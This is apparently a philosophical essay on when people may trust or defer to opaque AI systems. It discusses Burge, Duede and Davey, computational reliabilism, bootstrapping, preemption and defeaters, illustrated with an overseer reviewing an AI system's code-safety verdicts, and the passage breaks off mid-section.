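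Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, side with Burge against Tymoczko and then ask whether the same defence works for neural networks. They start with a mathematician who, in the middle of a proof, remembers that she has already proved a lemma (a smaller result that she needs for the main one) and carries on without testing her memory. Her finished proof contains no premise about how good her memory is, because she infers the theorem from the reasoning she remembers, not from the fact that she remembers it. Burge calls memory a rational resource, something that people draw on in reasoning and may trust unless they have grounds for doubt. He contrasts it with a thermometer, which people need evidence to trust because relying on it involves more than reasoning.

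Duede and Davey class Appel and Haken's program with memory. It checked each case as the two mathematicians would have, only faster and without getting tired. At any point they could in principle have said which map the computer was checking and how. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent to its users. Because the computer was carrying out their own reasoning, Appel and Haken could infer the theorem from that reasoning without Tymoczko's premise. They did not need evidence that the hardware was free of faults, though learning of a fault would have defeated their justification.

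This supports default trust in a machine, but it covers less than it first appears to. Appel and Haken had to test the program to establish that it did what they intended. Duede and Davey say the tests showed that the computer could provide a justification, and were not themselves the justification. That may be right, but the distinction saves no work for an overseer who has to arrange the tests. The program was also transparent to Appel and Haken in particular. Someone who cannot read programs has to take their word for how it works, and so relies on ordinary human testimony.

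To explain what a neural network lacks, Duede and Davey use a distinction from Kathleen Creel:

- A system is *algorithmically transparent* to the extent that people know and understand the procedure it follows.
- It is *structurally transparent* to the extent that they can see how its code carries out that procedure.

Appel and Haken's program had both kinds of transparency, even though nobody could read through the whole run. The process of training a neural network also has both, and students often program it in an introductory course, but the trained network generally has neither. Anyone with access can print out its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, but usually nobody can work out from them what rule leads from a given input to a given answer.

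Suppose a mathematician trains a neural network on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines and can represent maps. Four colours are enough for some of the graphs but not for others. She tests the network on new graphs and it makes no mistakes. Then she runs it on Appel and Haken's 1,834 cases, and it classifies all of them as four-colourable. She could say which graph the network was working on at any moment, but not how it was evaluating that graph, so she cannot regard it as having done her reasoning for her. Duede and Davey conclude that she has only inductive support, based on the network's past success, though they describe this support as strong.

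The strength of the evidence from testing depends on the size of the test, because the theorem needs all 1,834 answers to be right. If the network made no mistakes on 10,000 test graphs, its true error rate could be as high as 0.03% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of at least one mistake in the 1,834 cases is about 42%, assuming that mistakes are independent and the cases are no harder than the test graphs. The test record can therefore make each answer nearly certain and still leave the theorem in serious doubt. A transparent program avoids this problem because the justification for its answers comes from the steps themselves.

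Burge treats some human experts in the same way. He imagines a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. Other people can believe her results because she has been right so often, but they do not have the kind of justification that Appel and Haken had. This is hard to reconcile with the Acceptance Principle. A pupil who hears Pythagoras's theorem from a teacher without a proof can't follow the reasoning either, yet Burge thinks the pupil may believe it without any track record. Perhaps the difference is that the pupil could follow the proof if the teacher gave it. If so, the default depends on reasoning that somebody could check, and it would not cover a bare verdict from a neural network, for the same reason that it does not cover the genius's results.

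One might object that nobody can follow the workings of human memory either, so if opacity disqualifies a neural network, it is hard to see why memory should count as a rational resource. Duede and Davey can answer that the mathematician followed the reasoning for the lemma when she first proved it, and that memory only stored the result. Similarly, when she reads a proof on paper, she doesn't know how her brain turns ink into symbols, but she can follow the proof. On this reading, the thing that stores or delivers a piece of reasoning can be opaque as long as someone can follow the reasoning itself.

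### Adding a proof-checker

That leaves room for opaque systems whose answers people can check. Duede and Davey describe a 2023 project in which researchers used a language model to search for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. The model wrote short programs for building such sets, a scoring function ranked the results, and the system gave earlier programs back to the model as material for new ones. The largest known set in eight dimensions had 496 points. The project found one with 512, and mathematicians then confirmed that it was correct. Nobody needed to understand how the model had come up with the program, because people can check directly whether any three points in the set lie on a line.

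Other answers come with proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Duede and Davey propose making the model write its proof in a formal language, as a sequence of small steps, and running a separate program to check it. The checker confirms that the proof starts from accepted axioms and that each step follows from earlier ones by a standard rule. Someone watching could in principle say which step it was on and which inference it was confirming. The checker is therefore transparent in the same way as Appel and Haken's program, and a mathematician may accept its result on the same terms. Her knowledge comes from the checker, so the language model's opacity no longer matters. If the model states a theorem without a proof, she again has to rely on its track record.

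On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. According to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. That is roughly 325 manuscripts, which leaves about 400 without such code.

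The sign error was a rebutting defeater for the three withdrawn papers as they stood. For the other papers without proof code, it was a weaker and different kind of evidence, showing that the model could make such a mistake in a finished manuscript. It did not weaken the case for any theorem that had already passed a proof-checker, because the checker would have rejected a proof with a false step, however often the model made one. The withdrawal rate of only 0.4%, or three papers in 722, is weak grounds for accepting the 400 or so unchecked papers, because it was counted after one day and mathematicians need longer than that to read hundreds of papers.

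A proof checker guarantees only the statement as written in the formal language. If a definition in the code differs slightly from the one mathematicians use, a flawless proof can establish a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. So a person has to read and understand the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

An overseer of software has a harder task because "safe" has no agreed formal definition, and Duede and Davey leave open how far transparent checkers could help outside mathematics. She could have someone write a precise rule, such as "no request may return an invoice unless the customer's identity matches the account", and run a program that proves whether a change obeys it. If the program proved that the billing change obeys the rule, she would have very good grounds for believing so, but she would still be relying on the AI system for everything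 else that "safe" might cover.

### Trust earned by a track record

Most verdicts come without a proof, and for these the natural alternative is to treat the system as an instrument and find out how well it works. Durán and Formanek, whose definition of opacity came up earlier, developed a theory of this kind for computer simulations in 2018 and called it computational reliabilism. As Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, explains it, scientists may rely on a simulation that they cannot follow, as long as they can show that it consistently produces reliable results. The evidence comes from outside the opaque process, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of it. Each has a rough counterpart in code review:

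- *Verification and validation.* Scientists check that a program computes what it should and that its results match the world. An overseer could give the system changes in which engineers have planted known faults.
- *Robustness analysis.* Scientists vary the assumptions and see whether the result holds. She could rename the variables in a program, which should make no difference to the verdict.
- *A history of successes and failures.* She could look up how many of the changes that the system passed later caused an incident.
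- *Expert knowledge.* A security specialist could tell her which kinds of fault a system like this one tends to miss.

Durán and Formanek's theory therefore supports accepting verdicts only with positive evidence of reliability. The basic version of reliabilism in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* does not require such evidence, only a highly reliable process and the absence of defeaters. Suppose two overseers have identical screens and information, but one has an excellent system and the other a poor one. According to basic reliabilism, only the overseer with the excellent system may believe its verdicts, and she may do so from the first day. This is a form of default trust, but it gives neither overseer any advice, because neither can tell whether her system is the excellent one.

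Jonathan Vogel raised a well-known objection to basic reliabilism in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked it and knows nothing about how well it works. One day she sees that it reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. Basic reliabilism counts her beliefs about the reading and the tank as justified. From these she concludes that the gauge was right this time. The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons in the same way. After ten days she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record and must be reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Every step seems to be allowed, yet Roxanne has learned nothing about whether her gauge works, since she would have recorded ten successes even if the needle had been stuck.

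An overseer would be bootstrapping if she accepted 1,000 "safe" verdicts, listed all 1,000 changes as safe, compared the verdicts with that list and reported 100% accuracy. A team could easily do this by accident if it scored a new version of a system against answers from an earlier version. The score would measure how often the two versions agreed, and any mistake they shared would count as correct.

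The objection also applies to theories other than reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that a theory permits bootstrapping whenever it lets a source justify a person's beliefs before the person has any justification for thinking the source reliable. Phenomenal conservatism and the Acceptance Principle both do that. The obvious remedy is to require that justification first, but Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, explains why this seems to cause a serious problem for perception. People seem to need a reason to think their senses reliable before they can trust them, but they also seem unable to find out whether their senses are reliable without using them. If both claims are true, nobody has a justified belief about anything they see.

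The dilemma is much less severe when an overseer is deciding whether to trust a machine. She can read some of the code herself, ask a tester to try the billing page or wait to see whether customers complain, and none of this depends on the system's verdicts. Gathering evidence before she trusts the system may take only a week of spot checks, whereas a person who demanded evidence before trusting her eyes could never get started. One of the best arguments for trusting perception by default is that there is no alternative. That argument does not carry over to a machine whose answers people can check in some other way, but it regains some force when no person or other instrument can settle the question.

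Some reliabilists argue that their theory never allowed Roxanne's conclusion. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, argues that the objection depends on too crude an understanding of "reliable" and does not arise under a better one. Another proposal adds the condition that a person must have tested a method against her other methods before it can justify her beliefs. Roxanne would fail this condition because she has never compared the gauge with anything else. But a reliabilist who adds it comes close to requiring positive evidence.

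A defender of default trust can give a more modest reply, which distinguishes accepting a verdict from using it as evidence that the system is reliable. The overseer may believe that the billing change is safe because the system returned "safe", but she may not count that verdict as a success in the system's record. A record is evidence of reliability only if it would probably have looked worse had the system been unreliable. Results from tests with planted faults clearly meet this standard. A history without incidents meets it only for faults that would cause a noticeable incident, so a year without complaints is poor evidence that no customer's invoices have leaked. An expert's opinion does not meet it if the expert came to trust the system only by seeing its verdicts go unchallenged.

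### Whether someone has to answer for the verdict

Koskinen argues that a good track record would still not be enough for trust. She draws on a common view in the philosophy of science that scientists have to trust most of their colleagues' work because they cannot check it. Trust in this sense is more than reliance, because a person who trusts a colleague can be betrayed, for instance by faked data, whereas a person who relies on a rope can only be disappointed. Only someone who can take responsibility for their actions can properly be trusted. Ordinary instruments fit this view because people are responsible for them. People who cross a bridge trust the engineers who built it, and a biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust those who do.

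Koskinen thinks opaque AI systems break this chain, because the system cannot take responsibility and nobody else understands its workings well enough to take full responsibility for it. She gives the example of a printed sticker that researchers designed to confuse image classifiers. To a person it looks like a small, colourful jumble, but when it appears in a photograph, the classifiers label the scene a toaster almost whatever else is in it, and it isn't entirely clear why. A scientist would notice if a program labelled a seagull as a toaster, but she might well miss an equally serious but less absurd error. Koskinen grants that computational reliabilism describes how scientists actually use these systems, but she objects that it explains only why they rely on them and leaves out who is responsible.

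Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that people can take responsibility for something without fully understanding how it works. Parents do not understand every process in a three-year-old's brain, but they are commonly liable if the child damages a neighbour's property. Researchers do not fully understand their own thinking either, as Koskinen agrees. If full understanding were necessary, no scientist could take responsibility even for her own conclusions. Peters proposes requiring only that people can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable, which developers can do without being able to read the weights. He also warns that Koskinen's stricter condition could let companies disclaim responsibility for a product on the ground that nobody understands it.

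Koskinen had anticipated the comparison with human minds. She says that scientists accept a colleague's claim because of a justification that others can examine, not because of the hidden process that led to it. An opaque system may have no justification to offer beyond a rough reconstruction of what it did. Peters answers that researchers' explanations of their own conclusions are often reconstructions too. This may be true of how they arrived at an idea, but it doesn't affect the argument they publish. Others can check a proof even if its author has forgotten, or never knew, what made her think of it. Koskinen's position here is close to Duede and Davey's. She doesn't object to scientists using an opaque system to find a hypothesis and then justifying it by other means, so she should have no objection to the manuscripts with checkable proofs.

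Peters has the stronger argument about responsibility, but his example of the child also shows that accepting responsibility for the source of a claim gives others little reason to believe the claim. Having to pay for a broken window doesn't put parents in a position to vouch for what their three-year-old says about who broke it. Similarly, a software company can accept liability for every change that its AI system passes, which would give customers somebody to hold to account if their invoices leaked. But that liability would be evidence that the billing change is safe only to the extent that the prospect of paying had led the company to test the system properly.

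## Whether a better judge's verdict should replace one's own reasons

Suppose the company has tested its AI system properly and found that it judges billing changes more accurately than the overseer does. She reads a change and thinks it is unsafe, but the system has returned "safe". She could weigh the verdict against her own opinion, or she could drop her opinion and believe the verdict. Philosophers call the second response preemption, which means letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons instead of adding it to them.

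### Zagzebski's thesis and the track-record argument

Linda Zagzebski, the best-known defender of preemption in matters of belief, adapted it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons for and against an action. Someone normally has this authority over her if she would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying his directives than by weighing those reasons herself.

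In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), Zagzebski applies both ideas to belief. A person should treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what he believes than by working the matter out herself. The fact that he holds a belief then replaces her other reasons for and against it. Zagzebski allows that even a GPS can be authoritative in this way, though she thinks authority between people is stronger because it involves trust.

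Unlike default trust, preemption requires the overseer to judge first that the system is better than she is, though she can later withdraw that judgement. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, cites Zagzebski's discussion of outrageous beliefs. If a doctor suddenly tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. On Jäger's reading, people who accept preemption may keep their own reasons in mind but should no longer base their belief on them.

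The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Raz says that once he follows a better judge, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". If he mixes in his own weaker judgement, his rate of mistakes rises again. His example is an investor in shares, who will do worse overall if he sometimes goes against a better adviser.

### When overriding does better than deferring

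Suppose, for example, that the overseer has time to read all 1,000 changes. The system is right on 95% of them, she is right on 80%, and her mistakes are independent of the system's. Both will be right on 760 changes and both wrong on 10. The system alone will be right on 190 and she alone on 40, so they will disagree on 230.

Suppose also that in 30 of these disagreements she has information the system lacked, such as a message from a tester. The table compares five policies.

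| Policy | Verdicts she overrides | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Defer every time | 0 | 950 |
| Override on every disagreement | 230 | 800 |
| Override on a random half of disagreements | 115 | 875 |
| Override only with extra information, and be right in 24 of 30 cases | 30 | 968 |
| Override only with extra information, and be right in 12 of 30 cases | 30 | 944 |

An overseer who overrides the machine whenever they disagree always ends up with her own opinion, so her accuracy falls to 80%. This policy would beat full deference only if she were the more accurate judge overall. Overriding half the time gives an accuracy halfway between the two. Raz's argument is correct about both policies.

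The case for full deference fails for an overseer who chooses her disagreements well. Each override that corrects a wrong verdict adds one correct decision, and each that replaces a right verdict removes one. If she overrides *n* verdicts and is right in a share *q* of those cases, the number of correct decisions changes by *n*(2*q* − 1). She therefore does better than full deference whenever she is right in more than half of her overrides, even if she is the weaker judge overall. With the tester's messages, she is right in 80% of her 30 overrides and gains 18 correct decisions. If the extra information is poor and she is right in only 40%, she loses six.

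She also has to recognise which information the system lacked. If she is right in 24 of the 30 special cases, she is right in only 16 of the other 200 disagreements, or 8%. If she overrode the system in about 21 of those 200 because she wrongly thought she knew something extra, she would cancel the gain from the special cases. Someone who often makes this mistake would do better to defer every time.

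It can be hard to tell what an authority has taken into account. Jäger retells a story from the logician Józef Maria Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and gave no reason. Bocheński eventually obeyed, though his own reasons may have been good ones that the instructor had never considered.

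Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend preemption, have a reply to cases of extra information. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but someone looks up on a clear evening and cannot see it. Constantin and Grundmann say that she now has a method at least as good as the astronomer's, so the question no longer falls within the astronomer's domain. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose her authority if the person did see the comet. Constantin and Grundmann's reply still allows an overseer to act on extra information. If a tester has shown her that customers can open each other's invoices, she should reject the change, whether this counts as an exception to preemption or as a limit on the system's domain.

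### What an ordinary disagreement is worth

Even when the overseer shouldn't override the system, her opinion is useful. In the worked case, 40 of the system's 50 mistakes are among the 230 disagreements. The system is wrong in 17% of those cases, but in only 1.3% of the cases where she agrees with it. If she ignored her own opinion, she would be 95% confident in every verdict, which is too high when she disagrees with the system and too low when she agrees.

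Katherine Dormandy makes the general point in terms of probability. If a person has her own reason for a conclusion, and it is independent of the authority's belief, the two together support the conclusion better than the authority's belief alone. Preemptionists reply that this often counts the same reason twice, because the authority has probably already considered it. Jäger is unconvinced, because the fact that an authority's belief is partly based on a reason is different from the reason itself.

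The two may be distinct and still be right or wrong together. If the overseer and the system both think a change is safe because it passed the same test, a fault in the test would mislead them both, so her agreement adds little. The 1.3% figure depends on her mistakes being independent of the system's. If she also misjudged every change that the system got wrong, their disagreements would include none of its mistakes.

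Arnon Keren accepts preemption but does not accept the track-record argument for it. Keren points out that an investor must either sell a share or keep it, whereas a believer can suspend judgement. If the overseer suspended judgement in every disagreement, she would have 760 true beliefs and 10 false ones, instead of 950 and 50. She would give up 190 truths to avoid 40 falsehoods, which is worthwhile if a false belief is more than 4.75 times as bad as a true one is good.

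Zagzebski answers that an authority can suspend judgement too, and that a person will have the best record if she suspends judgement whenever the authority does. But the system reached its verdict without access to the overseer's opinion, so it could not have allowed for the disagreement. Zagzebski also accepts that someone who hates falsehood more than she loves truth may reasonably suspend judgement more often, and an overseer of payment code has good reason to put avoiding falsehood first.

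### Lange's total evidence view

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to machines. Lange calls a system an artificial epistemic authority for a user if it is substantially better placed than she is to answer questions in some domain, it can help her answer them, and she correctly recognises this. The definition comes from Jäger, who says someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Lange doesn't require the system to have beliefs. AI preemptionism is the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons.

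Lange thinks this view is attractive because some specialised systems are very accurate and never get tired. But he argues that three standard objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is opaque. One is that authorities do not know everything. The user of an opaque system can't see what it considered, and its good record may lead her to assume that it considered everything she knows. In the worked case, an overseer who assumed this would miss the 18 correct decisions that her extra information could have gained her. A preemptionist could reply that she has misjudged the system's domain, but Lange argues that opacity makes this misjudgement more likely.

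Another objection, from Jennifer Lackey, is that preemption can trap people in irrational communities. Someone brought up among extremists will probably choose extremists as authorities, and will then have set aside the reasons she could have used to criticise them. Lange thinks AI systems make this worse because they influence what people read and lack familiar signs of error, such as hesitation. Jäger notes that Lackey's objection works only if believing that someone is an authority is enough to make him one. Lange's definition of authority requires real superiority, so his worry is better understood as being about how users would discover that a system is not an authority. Lange may also exaggerate the lack of warning signs. He mentions that a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question can change with the order of the options, and an overseer can test for this.

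The last of the three is that preemption makes people stop relying on good reasons. A doctor who defers to a colleague can often work out roughly why the colleague reached a diagnosis. If she defers to an opaque system, she may give up her own reasoning and get only an answer. This loss is serious if she wants to understand the illness, but smaller if she only wants the right diagnosis, which is what the track-record argument is about.

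Lange therefore proposes a total evidence view, in which the system's output is a "contributory reason" that the user combines with her own. Under the rule he draws from this view, she defers unless at least one of four conditions gives her grounds to withhold or reconsider deference. One condition is that she has reasons the system plausibly did not consider. Even then, she need not override the verdict at once, because she can give the system the new information and ask again.

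That final instruction is in tension with the rest of the view. Suppose the overseer finds the logic of the billing change suspicious but knows nothing the system did not. On the total evidence view, her suspicion still counts against the verdict, but under the rule she defers, as a preemptionist would. Zagzebski also lets a person stop treating someone as an authority, so the two positions are closer in practice than Lange's contrast suggests.

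One way to keep both Lange's rule and the idea that the overseer's own reasons count is to let the rule determine which answer she accepts, while her reasons affect how confident she is in it. Lange does not draw this distinction. In the worked case, the system is right in 83% of disagreements, so weighing the evidence properly would never lead her to override it in an ordinary disagreement. But it would lower her confidence in the system's answer from 95% to 83%, which could be reason enough to ask a colleague to look at the code.

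Lange's rule applies only to authorities, and he says few current systems qualify. A system needs sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to detect when a reason for doubt arises. Specialised medical imaging systems come close if they have undergone rigorous clinical validation. Lange's default of deference therefore begins only once there is positive evidence that a system is reliable. He adds that weighing a system's output against one's own reasoning helps professionals keep their skills.

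### Whether accuracy is enough for authority

On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more than a novice. Knowing something requires believing it, so a system without beliefs cannot be an authority. Rico Hauswald rejects this conclusion, according to Mizrahi (2025) in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*. Hauswald argues that people rely on language models much as novices rely on authorities, so we must either deny that models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or change the standard view.

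Hauswald changes the standard view by saying that a person defers to a model when she treats its outputs as indicators of truth strong enough for her to believe what they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to the truth. According to *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026), Hauswald bases his analysis partly on cases in which people already defer to things other than AI that have no beliefs or do not give testimony.

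This makes deferring to a model much like reading a fuel gauge, and it avoids the question of whether a model is a rational source in Burge's sense. It also allows for uneven reliability, since the same system could be an authority on billing code but not on a new programming language. Bell objects that revising concepts does little to answer the practical questions about AI, and prefers to reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. The objection has some force here, because Hauswald's definition specifies what reliability would entitle the overseer to do, but not how she can find out whether the system is reliable.

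Mizrahi argues that language models are "bullshit machines" in the philosophical sense, meaning that they produce statements without regard for whether they are true. He concludes that their outputs do not deserve the respect due to an authority. Like Koskinen, he also argues that they cannot take responsibility for what they produce. The first argument is a good reason for caution about an untested model. It is much weaker against a system that has been right 95% of the time in a fair test, because an instrument can be reliable without any regard for truth, as a thermometer is.

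In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine oppose the idea that people must rely on an AI system's predictions because the system is highly accurate. They argue that expertise also requires intellectual abilities and a relation to understanding that AI systems lack. But when a person successfully makes a system part of her own thinking, they argue, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. They conclude that questions about trust, and about any duty to defer, should concern this hybrid, not the system alone. According to a notice from the University of Zurich's biomedical ethics institute (IBME, *New Publication*), they allow AI systems only weak authority, in certain contexts.

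Accuracy may not be enough to make someone an expert, but a person can be an authority without being an expert. Jäger gives Michel Croce's example of a grandmother who can tell her grandchild how fish breathe although she knows little about fish. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, similarly say that comparing AI systems with experts is meant to show that the systems can be sources of authority, not that they are experts. The track-record argument requires only that a system be more accurate than its user.

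Understanding still matters when reliability is uneven. An engineer who understands why one payment routine is safe can usually judge a similar routine in another programming language, so her success with the first is some evidence that she will judge the second correctly. If a system's accuracy doesn't come from understanding, its record is weaker evidence that its verdicts on unfamiliar code are correct.

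### What the overseer should do on each view

The overseer has time to read only, say, 40 of the 1,000 changes. She has no opinion of her own about the other 960, so she has little that a verdict could replace or be weighed against. If the system has proved much more accurate than she is at judging a certain kind of change, and she has no defeater, Zagzebski and Lange would both have her accept its verdicts on that kind.

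They could disagree about the programming language that the company adopted last week. Zagzebski's test compares the system with the overseer, not with a fixed standard. If she knows so little about the language that her own opinion is no better than a coin toss, a system that is right 60% of the time could pass. Believing its verdict might then be her best route to the truth, but releasing the code on that basis would be reckless. Lange would have her not defer to the system until someone has validated it on the new language. Hauswald's account also requires the system's outputs to be reliable indicators for that language, and 60% is hardly enough.

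If her accuracy and the system's are as in the worked case, she will disagree with the system on about nine of the 40 changes she reads, and on average the system will be wrong about one or two of those nine. A preemptionist would have her accept all nine verdicts unless she has information that takes a case outside the system's authority, so her reading would serve mainly to test the system. On the total evidence view, she should normally keep the verdicts but be less confident in them, and she might ask a colleague to examine those nine changes first.

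Ferrario and colleagues would look at how she and the system work together. She could plausibly form a hybrid expert with it on the changes she reads, if she uses its output to examine the code and can judge when to question it. But clicking "accept" on the other 960 would hardly make the system part of her own thinking. On their view, her approval of those changes would give her colleagues little more reason to defer than the system's verdicts already did.

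## What counts as a defeater when reliability is uneven

Zagzebski and Lange both let the overseer stop deferring when she has a good enough reason for doubt. The rule that Lange proposes lists four situations that give her one:

- *Domain mismatch.* The question lies outside the domain in which the system has a validated record.
- *Reliability undermining.* Evidence suggests that the system is systematically biased or keeps making the same errors.
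- *Conflicting authority.* A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- *Novel evidence.* The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

### Which conditions rebut a verdict and which undercut it

Lange notes that defeaters can be rebutting or undercutting but does not sort the four conditions into these types. Sorting them matters because a rebutted verdict is probably false, while an undercut one leaves the overseer with roughly the evidence she would have without it.

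Domain mismatch is an undercutting defeater. When the system returns "safe" for a change in the language that the company adopted last week, the lack of validation on that language weakens the support for the verdict without being evidence that the change is dangerous. It is an unusual defeater because the overseer has learned nothing that counts against the system and only lacks evidence in its favour. A strict defender of default trust would say that she needs some reason to expect worse results on the new language, for example that few public programs use it, so the system's training data probably contained little of it. Lange counts the lack of validation itself as a defeater, which makes part of the demand for positive evidence an exception to default trust.

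Evidence of bias or recurring error usually undercuts a verdict too, but its effect can depend on what the verdict is. For example, spot checks might show that the system passes too many dangerous changes to login pages but almost never rejects a harmless one. This would weaken a verdict of "safe" on a login page change but leave "unsafe" fully credible. A bad enough record can even turn a verdict into evidence for the opposite. If 8 of every 10 login changes the system passed were unsafe, and far fewer login changes were unsafe overall, the overseer should treat the next "safe" as evidence that the change is unsafe.

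A conflicting verdict from a reliable source is a rebutting defeater, since a verdict of "unsafe" is evidence that the change is unsafe. How far it should move the overseer depends on how common unsafe changes are. Suppose 5% of changes are unsafe, and two systems with independent errors are each right 90% of the time, on safe and unsafe changes alike. After the first system returns "safe", she should be 99.4% confident that the change is safe. If the second then returns "unsafe", her confidence should fall back to 95%, where it was before either system ran, because this pair of verdicts occurs for 9% of safe changes and 9% of unsafe ones. Pollock's advice to withhold belief was for conflicts in which nothing else favours either side, but here the rarity of unsafe changes favours "safe". For payment code, a 5% chance that the change is unsafe may still be reason enough to have someone read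 it.

Novel evidence can do either, as the tester's demonstration and the engineer's discovery of the half-read file did for the billing change. Lange's wording also covers independent reasons that support the verdict. Those should not make anyone withhold deference, so the condition makes sense only for reasons against the verdict.

### Doubts about the overseer, and doubts she should have had

The four conditions concern the system and the question. An overseer can also have evidence about how well she is handling her evidence, which epistemologists call higher-order evidence. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, a medical resident chooses a treatment and then learns that he has been awake for 36 hours. Learning this gives him reason to doubt that he drew the right conclusion from the test results, even though it isn't evidence about the patient and doesn't weaken the results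 themselves.

Under default trust, an overseer's conclusion that no defeater is present is the one most exposed to doubts about her own reliability. Suppose her company hides ten obvious warnings, such as failed tests, among the AI verdicts she reviews in the afternoon, and she notices four. She now has a reason to doubt every afternoon verdict she accepted because she saw nothing wrong, even though she has learned nothing new about the system or the code. She should search those cases again for warnings, since retesting the system would not reveal the ones she missed.

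Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has argued that someone in the resident's position may still know the right diagnosis if he reasoned well, although he would be unreasonable to carry on as before. This dispute about knowledge is important, but it makes little difference to an overseer's policy, because both sides consider it unreasonable to ignore the news.

An overseer could avoid all these doubts by never looking for them. Jennifer Lackey addresses this with *normative* defeaters, which are doubts or beliefs that a person ought to have, given the evidence available to her, whether or not she has them. If the tester's message reached the overseer's inbox at nine o'clock, she is not justified at eleven in believing that the billing change is safe, even if she hasn't opened the message. Sanford Goldberg connects this "ought" with what others are entitled to expect of someone in her role. If keeping up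 with the vendor's notices is part of her job, a notice that the system misreads certain files can count against her belief even if she has never seen it.

Critics answer that such an overseer has searched badly but that her belief still fits the evidence she has. For policy design, the more pressing problem is where the duty to search ends. Among 1,000 verdicts a day, some are almost certainly wrong for reasons someone could find in the company's logs. If every discoverable problem were a normative defeater, default trust would become a duty to check everything. Goldberg's account suggests a limit, because colleagues cannot reasonably expect her to read every log. A company could make the limit definite by listing the sources she must consult, such as test results, incident reports and the vendor's notices.

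When a company tries to fix a fault, the overseer has to decide whether the fix defeats the defeater, which it does only if it addresses the original reason for doubt. Learning that the engineer read the wrong day's log does this, because that log was the only reason to think the system received half a file. A successful test of the billing page is fresh evidence that this change is safe, but the verdicts on the half-read file and other long files are still worthless. Raising the length limit addresses the cause, but only for later verdicts, and the overseer can check the vendor's claim to have raised it by testing one long file. Asking the system whether it read everything is less useful, because a system that returned "safe" without the second half of the file might also return "yes" without it.

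### Whether an arithmetic mistake counts against a legal summary

Suppose the overseer also uses the system to summarise the licences of outside software components. One morning it calculates a 15% discount on a $240 invoice as $32 instead of $36. She has a rebutting defeater for that figure. Whether she also has an undercutting defeater for a licence summary from an hour earlier depends on whether she treats the mistake as an error about discounts, about numbers, or by this system in general. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes with different error rates, and nothing in the case itself determines which rate to use.

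A defender of narrow classes can appeal to direct records. If the overseer has compared 100 summaries with the full licences and found two errors, she has a fair estimate of their error rate, and a mistake about a discount barely changes it. Similarly, few people would dismiss a lawyer's reading of a contract because she is bad at splitting restaurant bills. Wide classes would also make default trust useless with systems as uneven as current ones. If an absurd mistake on one simple task counted against everything a system produced, the overseer would have a defeater for every verdict, including those on questions the system nearly always gets right.

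On the other hand, the same weights produce all of a model's answers, so the wrong discount may come from a fault that also affects the summaries, such as skipping part of the input. Narrow classes also make it easy to explain failures away. After each mistake, the overseer could define a new class, such as "discounts on invoices in dollars", and treat the rest of the record as unaffected. She would then doubt the system only on the kinds of question it had already got wrong.

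Narrow classes also leave her with less evidence about each one. If she makes 1,000 spot checks without finding an error and treats them as one class, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. If she divides them evenly among 50 classes, she has only 20 checks in each, and for any one class she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%.

A mistake on one task is a reason to doubt the system on another if its cause would also affect the other task, and the overseer can put rough numbers on this. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the system reads its input properly, and that if it does, 2% of its licence summaries are wrong. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a general fault makes it skip passages, and that if so, 20% are wrong. Overall, she expects 3.8% of the summaries to be wrong.

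Suppose the system now gets the discount wrong. If a system with the general fault is ten times as likely to make this mistake as one without it, her probability that the system has the fault rises from 10% to 53%, and she should expect errors in 11.5% of summaries. If the mistake is equally likely either way, it gives her no reason to doubt the summaries. And if she has already checked 100 summaries and found two errors, she can practically rule out the general fault, because a system that was wrong 20% of the time would almost never do so well. Direct checks can therefore justify limiting her doubt to a narrow class of tasks. Until she has made them, she should doubt the system on any task that the same fault could plausibly affect.

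### How uneven current models are

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions come in families of four closely related versions.

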